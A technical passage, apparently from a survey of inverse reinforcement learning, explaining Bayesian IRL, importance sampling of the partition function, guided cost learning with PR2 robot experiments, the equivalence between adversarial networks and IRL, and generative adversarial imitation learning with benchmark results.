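A neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of each action value, along with a learned representation that the kernel uses to compute correlations. The expert follows the Boltzmann model. As in 2011, the objective combines a fit to the demonstrations with a penalty for departing from the prior, but the penalty is now the KL divergence of a whole distribution over rewards from the prior.

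Bajgar and colleagues tested the method's uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90.1 per cent of states, compared with 52.1 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier scalable method. The method also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single estimate of the soft action values.

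In the same study, Bajgar and colleagues tested both of the uses proposed in 2011. On a simulated lunar lander, using the learner's uncertainty to choose where the expert's demonstrations should start worked substantially better than choosing at random. Using uncertainty to make the policy cautious helped much less. They measured the average return over the worst tenth of plausible rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100 under the true reward. A policy designed for those worst cases scored 49.7 and one that used only the mean reward scored 49.0, a difference well within the error. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 66.9 and the mean-reward policy 70.8.

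The intervals on the small grids are accurate partly because the experimenters drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution and the demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert, as the method assumes. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that the posterior could be narrow but centred on the wrong reward if the model of the expert is wrong. The relative probabilities of rewards that differ only by shaping depend entirely on the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

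Similar methods now exist for language models. One reward model in *RewardUQ* (2026) uses a network to turn each prompt-answer pair into a vector, then computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The reward is therefore a Gaussian process whose kernel is the dot product of the vectors. The model gives a standard deviation for each reward, but this reflects uncertainty only in the final weights, not in the network that produces the vectors.

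*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian IRL to a language model's objectives. It infers a distribution over the rewards that could explain which of two outputs the model favours, and uses the width of that distribution to measure ambiguity. A wrong model of behaviour can also make the distribution narrow, so the procedure separately checks whether the distribution is trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy.

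## Guided cost learning and its equivalence to a generative adversarial network

Gaussian processes and neural networks made the reward more flexible, but fitting it still took known dynamics, and nobody has an exact model of a plate touching a dish rack. A robot arm's joint angles and velocities are also continuous, so the partition function becomes an integral over all trajectories,

$$Z(\theta)=\int e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau,$$

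where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory τ, and no backward pass can compute it. Levine and Koltun's approximation around each demonstration copes with continuous states but still needs the dynamics.

### Importance sampling

The alternative is to estimate $Z$ from trajectories that the robot has carried out. Let $q(\tau)$ be the density with which some sampler produces trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by $q$ gives

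$$Z=\int\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\,q(\tau)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right]\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often the sampler picks each trajectory. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that can produce every trajectory, but its variance depends heavily on the sampler.

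Suppose there are only two trajectories, with rewards of 0 and −2, so that $Z=1+e^{-2}=1.135$. A uniform sampler draws each with probability 0.5, so a single draw gives an estimate of $Z$ of either 1/0.5 = 2 or 0.135/0.5 = 0.27. These average to 1.135, but neither is close to it. A sampler that draws in proportion to $e^R$ picks the two trajectories with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, and every draw gives an estimate of 1.135.

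The problem gets worse when good trajectories are rare. If one of a million trajectories has a reward of 0 and the rest have −20, $Z$ is about 1.002. A thousand uniform draws will almost always miss the good trajectory and give an estimate of 0.002.

The ideal sampler has density $p_\theta(\tau)=e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z$, which is the maximum-entropy distribution for the current reward. That seems circular, since the density contains $Z$. But the KL divergence of a sampler from this ideal is

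$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta(\tau)]-H(q)+\log Z,$$

and log $Z$ does not depend on $q$. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus therefore moves a policy towards the ideal sampler without knowing $Z$. Because the reward changes during training, the policy has to change with it.

### Relative entropy and path integral IRL

Earlier methods used simpler samplers. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the trajectory distribution closest in KL divergence to that of a baseline policy, among those whose feature counts lie within a small tolerance of the expert's. The solution is

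$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,T(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau},$$

where $T(\tau)$ is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory and $U(\tau)$ the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities. A sampling policy π produces the same trajectory with probability $T(\tau)\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of its own action probabilities. The importance weight is therefore $U(\tau)e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}/\pi(\tau)$. The unknown dynamics have cancelled, so the learner only has to act in the environment and record what happens. With a uniform baseline, however, this is the tractable formula of 2008, and the modelled agent can again choose its luck when outcomes are random.

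The sampler chose actions at random in the experiments on grids and a racetrack. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells where 30 per cent of moves failed, Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL with dynamics estimated from samples failed to recover the reward at the goal because the estimated dynamics were inaccurate. Both methods did well on a racetrack whose dynamics were easier to estimate.

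They also tried ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player tosses a ball on a string into a cup. From ten successful human attempts and 290 features, they learned a reward under which a simulated policy caught the ball every time, given 1,000 sampled trajectories. However, the policy search had a good start because it began from other recorded human movements, altered just enough for the ball to miss.

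Path integral IRL samples near the demonstrations, where good trajectories are more common. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) used it to learn rewards for grasping and other robot arm movements. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) drew 50 trajectories around a single demonstration of a point mass crossing a plane. After each fit, they added the trajectory that was best under the current reward. This adapted the sample set to the reward, but by only one trajectory per round, and finding that trajectory required a model of the dynamics.

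Both path integral methods left out the division by $q$. An unweighted average of $e^R$ over the samples estimates $\int q\,e^R d\tau$ instead of $Z$, so they in effect fit a distribution proportional to $q(\tau)e^{R(\tau)}$. The reward then only captures how the demonstrations differ from the samples. If the sampler imitated the expert perfectly, the best-fitting reward would be the same for every trajectory.

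### Training the sampler and the reward together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made the sampler a policy and trained it alongside the reward. Earlier methods found a new optimal policy each time the reward changed. In guided cost learning, the reward update is one step inside the training of a single policy. The first policy either explores at random or roughly follows the average demonstration. Each round then has four steps:

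1. Run the current policy and add the new trajectories to all those collected so far.
2. Draw a batch of demonstrations and a batch of samples, and add the demonstrations to the samples.
3. Change the reward so that the demonstrations become more probable, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh batches.
4. Move the policy a small distance towards higher learned reward and entropy.

With weights $w_j=e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$, the third step follows the gradient

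$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{demos}}\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{samples}}w_j\nabla R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_{j\in\text{samples}} w_j}.$$

For a linear reward, this is the 2008 gradient with a weighted average over samples in place of the model's exact feature counts. Following it raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the samples. It lowers the reward most for samples that have a high current reward but that the sampler seldom produces.

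Adding the demonstrations to the samples fixes a failure that Finn and colleagues often encountered with small batches. A flexible network can raise the reward of a demonstration by 10 without changing the reward of any sample. The estimate of $Z$ then stays the same and the demonstration's estimated log-likelihood rises by 10, so training can keep raising the reward indefinitely. If the demonstration is also among the samples, raising its reward raises the estimate of $Z$ too, and the gain levels off.

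The samples come from a series of policies, and weights based on only one of them can be enormous. Finn and colleagues therefore divided by the average density over all $k$ policies,

$$z_j=\Big[\frac1k\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k}q_\kappa(\tau_j)\Big]^{-1}.$$

Suppose a trajectory has density 0.001 under one policy and 0.5 under another. If it was sampled from the first policy, dividing $e^R$ by that policy's density multiplies it by 1,000, whereas dividing by the average of the two densities multiplies it by about 4. The average must also include the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so Finn and colleagues estimated it by fitting a single Gaussian to them.

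They adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014 for the fourth step. It fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step, using recent trajectories, and computes the best controller for those models. A limit on the KL divergence from the previous controller keeps the robot in states where the linear models are roughly valid. The limit also keeps the policy from being optimized too far for a poor early reward.

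### Two penalties on the reward

The networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks, and a few dozen demonstrations cannot determine that many. Finn and colleagues added two penalties. Written for a reward $r_t$ at time $t$, they are

$$g_{\text{rate}}=\sum_t\big[(r_{t+1}-r_t)-(r_t-r_{t-1})\big]^2,\qquad g_{\text{mono}}=\sum_t\big[\max(0,\;r_{t-1}-r_t-1)\big]^2.$$

The first penalty favours rewards that change at a constant rate along a trajectory. It is 0 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at successive steps, and 4 for rewards of 0, 0 and 2. The second applies only to demonstrations, on the assumption that an expert makes steady progress towards a goal. Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging strict progress, but the formula penalises only a fall in reward of more than 1 per step.

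In simulation, the constant-rate penalty improved performance in all four settings tested, and without it the robot arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties are reasonable for placing a plate or filling a cup, but the progress penalty would be a poor fit for a repetitive task such as walking. With either penalty, part of the learned reward's shape comes from the designers' assumptions rather than the demonstrations.

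### Simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues first checked the method on a point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew, using 40 demonstrations. The KL divergence between the learned and true distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the demonstrations' true densities and 273 with the Gaussian estimate, so the estimate did little harm. Without importance weights, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but varied too much, as one would expect if the reward explains only the difference between demonstrations and samples. Without the entropy bonus, the trajectories did not vary at all.

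The three main simulated tasks were steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from policies trained on a known reward. The baselines were relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL. Finn and colleagues extended both to use neural-network rewards, so the comparison mostly tests the choice of sampler.

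Guided cost learning could generally learn more complex tasks than the baselines. Drawing more samples usually did not help the baselines, because the samples came from the same fixed distribution, and a sampler that almost never produces good behaviour needs an impractical number of draws.

### Plates and almonds

The real-robot tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The learned policies directly set the torques in one arm's seven joints. People guided the arm by hand to provide 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task.

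In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The demonstrations covered nine positions along the rack, and the test used a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken. A reward the researchers wrote by hand produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate.

In the second task, the robot poured 15 almonds from one cup into another. The only information about the target cup's position came from camera images, which a separately trained network had reduced to a few feature points. The score was the share of almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

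The baseline was relative entropy IRL, the better of the two baselines tested in simulation. On the pouring task, Finn and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that was quadratic in the network's inputs. For guided cost learning, the table compares the policy trained along with the reward to a new policy trained on the finished reward.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, original policy | Guided cost learning, new policy |
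|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning used slightly fewer samples than the baseline. On the dish task, for example, it used 90 samples to learn the reward, while the baseline used 100. Its lead over relative entropy IRL is too large to be due to chance. The quadratic reward failed, which suggests that pouring needs a more flexible one. An attempt to learn a reward directly from camera pixels also failed, because too many rewards fitted the data.

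For anyone who wants the reward itself, the most important result is that success on the pouring task fell from 84.7 to 34 per cent when a new policy was optimised from scratch on the finished reward. The samples constrain the reward only in states the earlier policy visited. A new policy visits other states, where the reward may be wrongly high. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards for complex tasks tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They suggest running the whole method again for each new cup position, then keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That works, but the robot has to practise every time, and the reward is used only to train the policy.

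### Later changes to the estimate

Recent methods still sample behaviour that suits the current reward, but simplify the partition function. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) solve for the best trajectory under the current reward and compare it with the demonstration. They accept new weights only if the next trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in its features or total reward. In one set of tests they kept only the latest trajectory, so the sum had two terms and no longer approximated $Z$. On three obstacle courses for a point mass, the method converged in six, two and two rounds. A path integral method that sampled around the demonstration did not learn to avoid the obstacles. Mehrdad and colleagues assume a linear reward and dynamics that an optimal-control solver can use, which makes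 the problem much easier than the PR2's.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer an opponent's goals while the opponent is still acting. The guided cost learning loss makes this awkward because it contains the logarithm of a sum over samples, so each new sample changes the contribution of all the others. They replaced the loss with an upper bound that is a plain sum, so that the network can learn from each observation as it arrives. The bound requires limits on both the reward and the sampler's density. Their method outperformed several leading IRL algorithms on standard simulated tasks.

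### A discriminator that contains the reward

Guided cost learning alternates between training a reward function to separate demonstrations from the policy's samples and training the policy to score higher under that reward. A generative adversarial network trains its discriminator and generator in much the same way. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the two procedures are equivalent if the discriminator has a particular form.

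An ordinary discriminator estimates the ratio $p/(p+q)$ with a free-form network, where $p$ is now the density of the expert's trajectories. But if the generator is a policy with explicit action probabilities, $q$ is available, and only $p$ remains to be learned. Using the maximum-entropy model for $p$ gives

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

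The log-odds of $D$ are $R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau)$. In code, $D$ is an ordinary classifier that computes the reward with a network, subtracts $\log q(\tau)$ and a trainable constant for $\log Z$, and applies a sigmoid.

In the example with rewards of 0 and −2, the expert's probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. Against a uniform sampler, the best discriminator outputs 0.64 for the better trajectory and 0.19 for the worse one. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both. The rewards differ by 2 in both cases, because the change in $D$ comes entirely from the change in log $q$.

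### Proof of the equivalence

Let $\mu=\frac12p+\frac12q$ be the even mixture of demonstrations and samples, and let

$$\tilde\mu(\tau)=\frac{1}{2Z}e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\frac12q(\tau)$$

be its density according to the current model. Then $D=e^{R_\theta}/(2Z\tilde\mu)$ and $1-D=q/(2\tilde\mu)$. Substituting these into the usual classification loss gives

$$L(D)=\log Z-\mathbb{E}_p[R_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]+2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu]+\log4.$$

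Start with $Z$, which the discriminator treats as one more parameter. Only the first and fourth terms depend on it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac1Z-\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta}}{Z^2\,\tilde\mu}\right]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta}}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

Guided cost learning uses this importance-sampling estimate when it adds the demonstrations to the samples and approximates their unknown density with the current model's. Training the classifier's constant therefore estimates the partition function.

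For the reward parameters, the second and fourth terms matter:

$$\nabla_\theta L(D)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla R_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta}}{Z\,\tilde\mu}\nabla R_\theta\right].$$

Guided cost learning maximises the estimated log-likelihood $\mathbb{E}_p[R_\theta]-\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{R_\theta}/\tilde\mu]$. Its gradient, with $\tilde\mu$ held fixed, is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla R_\theta]-\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{R_\theta}\nabla R_\theta/\tilde\mu]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{R_\theta}/\tilde\mu]}.$$

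The denominator is the optimal $Z$, so this equals $-\nabla_\theta L(D)$. Lowering the discriminator's loss is therefore the same step as raising the estimated likelihood. We can hold $\tilde\mu$ fixed because it only supplies the weights for estimating an integral whose value doesn't depend on them.

The policy is the generator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues gave it the sum of two common generator losses, $\log(1-D)$ and $-\log D$. The shared denominator cancels, leaving

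$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)-\log D]=\log Z-\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta]-H(q).$$

Since $\log Z$ is constant while the policy trains, the policy maximises reward plus entropy, exactly as in guided cost learning. If the loss were $\log(1-D)$ alone, the policy would have a different objective.

### Where the likelihood is only an estimate

The second result concerns the estimated likelihood, whose gradient can differ from the exact one. In the toll example, the exact gradient at a toll weight of 0 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the policy, like the model, takes the toll road half the time, 65 per cent of the trips in the even mixture use it. The importance weights all equal 1, so the discriminator's gradient is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15. The estimate is off because the weights are computed as if the demonstrations in the mixture came from the model.

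Here the error only halves the gradient step. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, had already proved that this always happens when the sampler is an exact copy of the current model, and noted that a larger learning rate compensates for it. Guided cost learning approaches that case as the policy's distribution approaches the one defined by the current reward. While the two distributions differ, the gradient may also point in the wrong direction.

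Goodfellow was studying noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. It uses a discriminator of the same form, but the samples come from a fixed noise distribution with a known density. As in the first step of the proof, training also yields the normalising constant (*How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, 2021). According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the main difference from generative adversarial networks is that noise-contrastive estimation learns a density inside the discriminator, whereas an adversarial network learns a sampler. Finn, Christiano and colleagues' construction learns both the density and the sampler.

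### Energy-based models

The same construction applies outside control. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines an energy-based model as one that gives each outcome $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, where the energy $E$ can be almost any function. Maximum entropy IRL is the case where $x$ is a trajectory and the energy is the negative reward. The main difficulty is again the partition function. A common approach draws samples by taking many small random steps, but it can take a very long time to move between separate groups of likely outcomes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues propose training a generator to supply the samples instead.

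Training an ordinary adversarial network doesn't produce a usable energy function. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. Suppose the generator already matches the data distribution but the discriminator still rates some samples above others. Training would then push the generator towards the higher-rated samples and away from the data distribution. The match is therefore stable only if the discriminator rates all samples equally.

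Dai and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the generator's objective in a related adversarial game. At the optimum, the pull towards better-rated samples balances the pull towards variety, and the discriminator can keep the log density of the data, up to a constant. The discriminator's value remains undetermined where the data have zero probability, so in IRL even a perfectly trained reward may provide little information about behaviour the expert never shows. Image generators usually have no computable density, so Dai and colleagues approximated the entropy, for instance from the distances between neighbouring samples.

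### What the equivalence requires

The proof requires that the generator's density can be computed for every trajectory. This is possible for a policy with explicit action probabilities, but generally not for a network that turns random noise into pictures. When it is possible, one could also fit the generator directly by maximum likelihood, which for a policy means behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that adversarial training may still be better when the generator is too simple to represent all the data. Maximum likelihood makes such a generator spread over all the data, including the gaps between typical examples, while adversarial training favours realistic samples over varied ones. They support this with earlier work on IRL, since the paper contains no experiments.

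The proof also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Finn, Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that random outcomes change little, because the dynamics cancel from the likelihood ratios. They do cancel, but keeping $e^{R}/Z$ in the discriminator then gives the 2008 formula again. In the original gamble, the causal-entropy expert's action probability is one half on all three paths (safe, won and lost). A discriminator trained to the optimum therefore gives winning and losing the same reward as the safe path, even though the policy is correct.

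This discriminator classifies whole trajectories, which causes a practical difficulty because small per-step differences in log probability add up. If the model's and the policy's log probabilities differ by 0.1 per step in the same direction, the odds after 100 steps are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The discriminator's output is then almost exactly 0 or 1, and a few samples can dominate the estimate of $Z$. The 2017 paper that introduced adversarial IRL was the first to test the trajectory-level discriminator.

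## Generative adversarial imitation learning

On the PR2, guided cost learning produced a policy that poured almonds well, but the reward it learned was much less useful for training another policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon asked why a learner should fit a reward at all if only the policy matters. Researchers often judge IRL methods by the policies they produce, yet many of these methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes. Ho and Ermon first worked out which policy results from IRL followed by reinforcement learning. They then derived an algorithm, now known as GAIL, that trains such a policy directly.

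### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t}\gamma^tP(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

It amounts to a list of feature counts with one feature for every pair, so it gives the value of a policy under any reward whatever:

$$V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The two drivers from the earlier empty-road example both have a right-lane count of 5 when γ = 0.9. Each starts in either lane with equal probability. One tosses a coin at every step and the other never changes lane.

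| State and action | Tosses every step | Never changes lane |
|---|---|---|
| Right lane, keep | 2.5 | 5 |
| Right lane, change | 2.5 | 0 |
| Left lane, keep | 2.5 | 5 |
| Left lane, change | 2.5 | 0 |

The right-lane count can't separate these drivers, but the occupancy measure can.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

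$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}T(s\mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a).$$

The driver who never changes lane satisfies the equation for the right lane, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Conversely, any non-negative ρ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. The equations are linear, so the occupancy measures form a convex set, and a problem that is awkward to state over policies can become a convex problem over ρ.

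An occupancy measure determines its policy only in the states that the policy visits. In other states, recovering the policy means dividing zero by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove this in *Matching Multiple Experts* and show why it matters when several agents interact. A lone imitator that matches the expert exactly never reaches the unvisited states, but in a game an opponent can steer play into them. They describe a game in which a player who perfectly copies the expert's occupancy measure is still open to losses proportional to the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

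### Inverse reinforcement learning as a saddle point

Ho and Ermon started from maximum causal entropy IRL but allowed every function of state and action as a reward. With so much freedom, a finite set of demonstrations is easy to overfit, so they added a convex penalty ψ on the reward, called a regulariser. Writing $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ for the discounted total reward of a policy and $H(\pi)$ for its causal entropy, IRL solves

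$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\psi(r).$$

Without ψ this is the causal-entropy likelihood. Reinforcement learning then takes the winning reward and finds the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)$. Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps together yield the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\sup_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

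The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of the penalty $\psi$. It is the largest amount by which the expert's expected return can exceed the policy's under any reward function, after subtracting the penalty for that reward function. It therefore acts as a distance between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, and the choice of $\psi$ determines which distance.

For example, suppose drivers face the toll choice once and take the toll road 80 per cent of the time, and let the penalty ψ be half the sum of the squared rewards. IRL gives the toll road a reward of 0.2 and the free road −0.2, and the causal-entropy policy for those rewards takes the toll road 60 per cent of the time. The conjugate of ψ is half the squared distance between the expert's and imitator's occupancy measures. Minimising this conjugate minus the policy's entropy also gives 60 per cent, without computing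 a reward. The imitator is more random than the expert because the penalty keeps the rewards small.

The proof treats IRL as a game between a reward and an occupancy measure, with the payoff

$$L(\rho,r)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)r(s,a)-\psi(r)-\bar H(\rho).$$

1. The last term is the causal entropy written as a function of ρ, $\bar H(\rho)=-\sum\rho(s,a)\log\big(\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')\big)$. Ho and Ermon show that it is strictly concave, so $L$ is strictly convex in ρ. It is also concave in $r$.
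2. The set of occupancy measures is convex and compact. A standard minimax theorem then gives $\min_\rho\max_rL=\max_r\min_\rho L$.
3. IRL solves the right-hand side and returns a reward $\tilde r$. The left-hand side is the direct problem, because maximising over $r$ turns the first two terms into $\psi^*$. Call its solution $\hat\rho$. The pair $(\hat\rho,\tilde r)$ is a saddle point, so $\hat\rho$ minimises $L(\rho,\tilde r)$.
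4. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ minimises the same function. Strict convexity allows only one minimiser, so both routes arrive at the same occupancy measure and hence the same policy.

The theorem applies when the sets of states and actions are finite, the regulariser is convex and any reward function is allowed. The convexity condition is mild because the regulariser only has to be convex in the reward values, not in a network's weights. Ho and Ermon note that the penalties in guided cost learning satisfy it. But a network can't represent every function, and training it is not a convex problem, so the theorem is only a guide for deep versions in continuous environments. The theorem also assumes that a best reward exists, and without a penalty none does if every driver takes the toll road.

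The theorem also explains why older methods were slow. When ψ is constant, the reward values are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two occupancy measures agree, just as the reward weights in the 2008 maximum-entropy method were the multipliers for matching feature counts. Classic IRL fixes the multipliers, solves for the best policy, adjusts the multipliers and repeats. This is dual ascent, which is efficient only when the inner problem is easy to solve. Classic IRL is slow because its inner problem is a full reinforcement learning problem.

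### Three regularisers

A constant regulariser penalises all reward functions equally, so any mismatch with the expert's occupancy measure incurs an infinite penalty and the policy must reproduce that measure exactly. This would be ideal with unlimited data, but with only a few recorded trajectories, almost every state-action pair has an observed count of zero, and exact matching would prevent the policy from ever visiting those pairs. It would also impose one constraint per state-action pair.

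A regulariser can instead be zero for rewards of the form $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with $\|w\|\le1$, and infinite for all others. Its conjugate is

$$\max_{\|w\|\le1}w\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\big)=\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|,$$

the distance between feature counts, so Abbeel and Ng's feature matching reappears with an entropy bonus. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to one, the distance is the policy's largest shortfall on any single feature, which is the criterion in Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic apprenticeship learning. These methods scale to large problems. But a policy can match the expert on every listed feature and still behave differently, as with the driver whose smoothness nobody measured.

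Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any positive reward and averages a penalty over the expert's data:

$$\psi_{GA}(r)=\mathbb{E}_E\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big]\quad\text{if } r>0 \text{ everywhere, and } \infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

The penalty per pair is smallest, at 1.39, for a reward of ln 2, or 0.69. It rises to 2.45 for a reward of 0.1 and 3.05 for a reward of 3. To find the conjugate, substitute $r=-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. The expert's reward cancels against the first part of the penalty, which leaves

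$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_E[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

This is the discriminator's problem in a generative adversarial network, with state-action pairs in place of images. If we scale the occupancy measures to sum to one, its maximum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, minus log 4.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the occupancy measures agree, so minimizing it can in principle give exact imitation, unlike matching a short list of features. Because the divergence is always finite, the penalty for visiting a state–action pair missing from the demonstrations is limited. In the toll example, a policy that chooses at random has a divergence of 0.05 from the drivers, out of a maximum of 0.69. The best discriminator outputs 0.62 for the toll road and 0.29 for the free road. The corresponding rewards, 0.96 and 0.34, push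 the policy towards the toll road.

### The algorithm

In Ho and Ermon's paper, the discriminator outputs the probability that a pair came from the learner, and the log of that probability is the cost. With $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the expert, GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises $\mathbb{E}_E[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]$.
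3. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward and, optionally, λ times the causal entropy as a bonus.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the last step, which limits the KL divergence between successive policies so that a noisy gradient estimate can't ruin the policy in a single update. The learner doesn't need to know the dynamics or compute a partition function, and it never queries the expert.

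Ho and Ermon point out that guided cost learning also alternates between the two kinds of step, though they derived GAIL quite differently. GAIL's discriminator classifies one state-action pair at a time, which avoids the extreme outputs that come from multiplying probabilities along a trajectory. Its form is also unrestricted, with no separate term for the reward.

### Nine control tasks

The experiments covered nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, a two-joint arm that must touch a target, to Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 observed quantities and 17 motors. Ho and Ermon trained an expert for each task by running TRPO on the true reward, and gave the learners segments of the expert's behaviour,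 each about 50 steps long.

The baselines were behavioural cloning, feature matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning. All used the same policy network architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the last two were allowed as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. The table gives average true returns for the smallest datasets on five of the harder tasks.

| Task | Segments | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
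|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance in almost every setting, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent, even with 240 segments. Cloning caught up on some other tasks as the data grew, scoring 3,384 on Hopper with 25 segments.

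GAIL's lead on most of these tasks is too large to doubt, but the individual numbers are less certain. For the five tasks in the table, the averages appear to come from 50 runs of a single trained policy. On the three classic tasks, the paper's text states that GAIL performed best throughout, but its table shows feature matching slightly ahead in a few settings.

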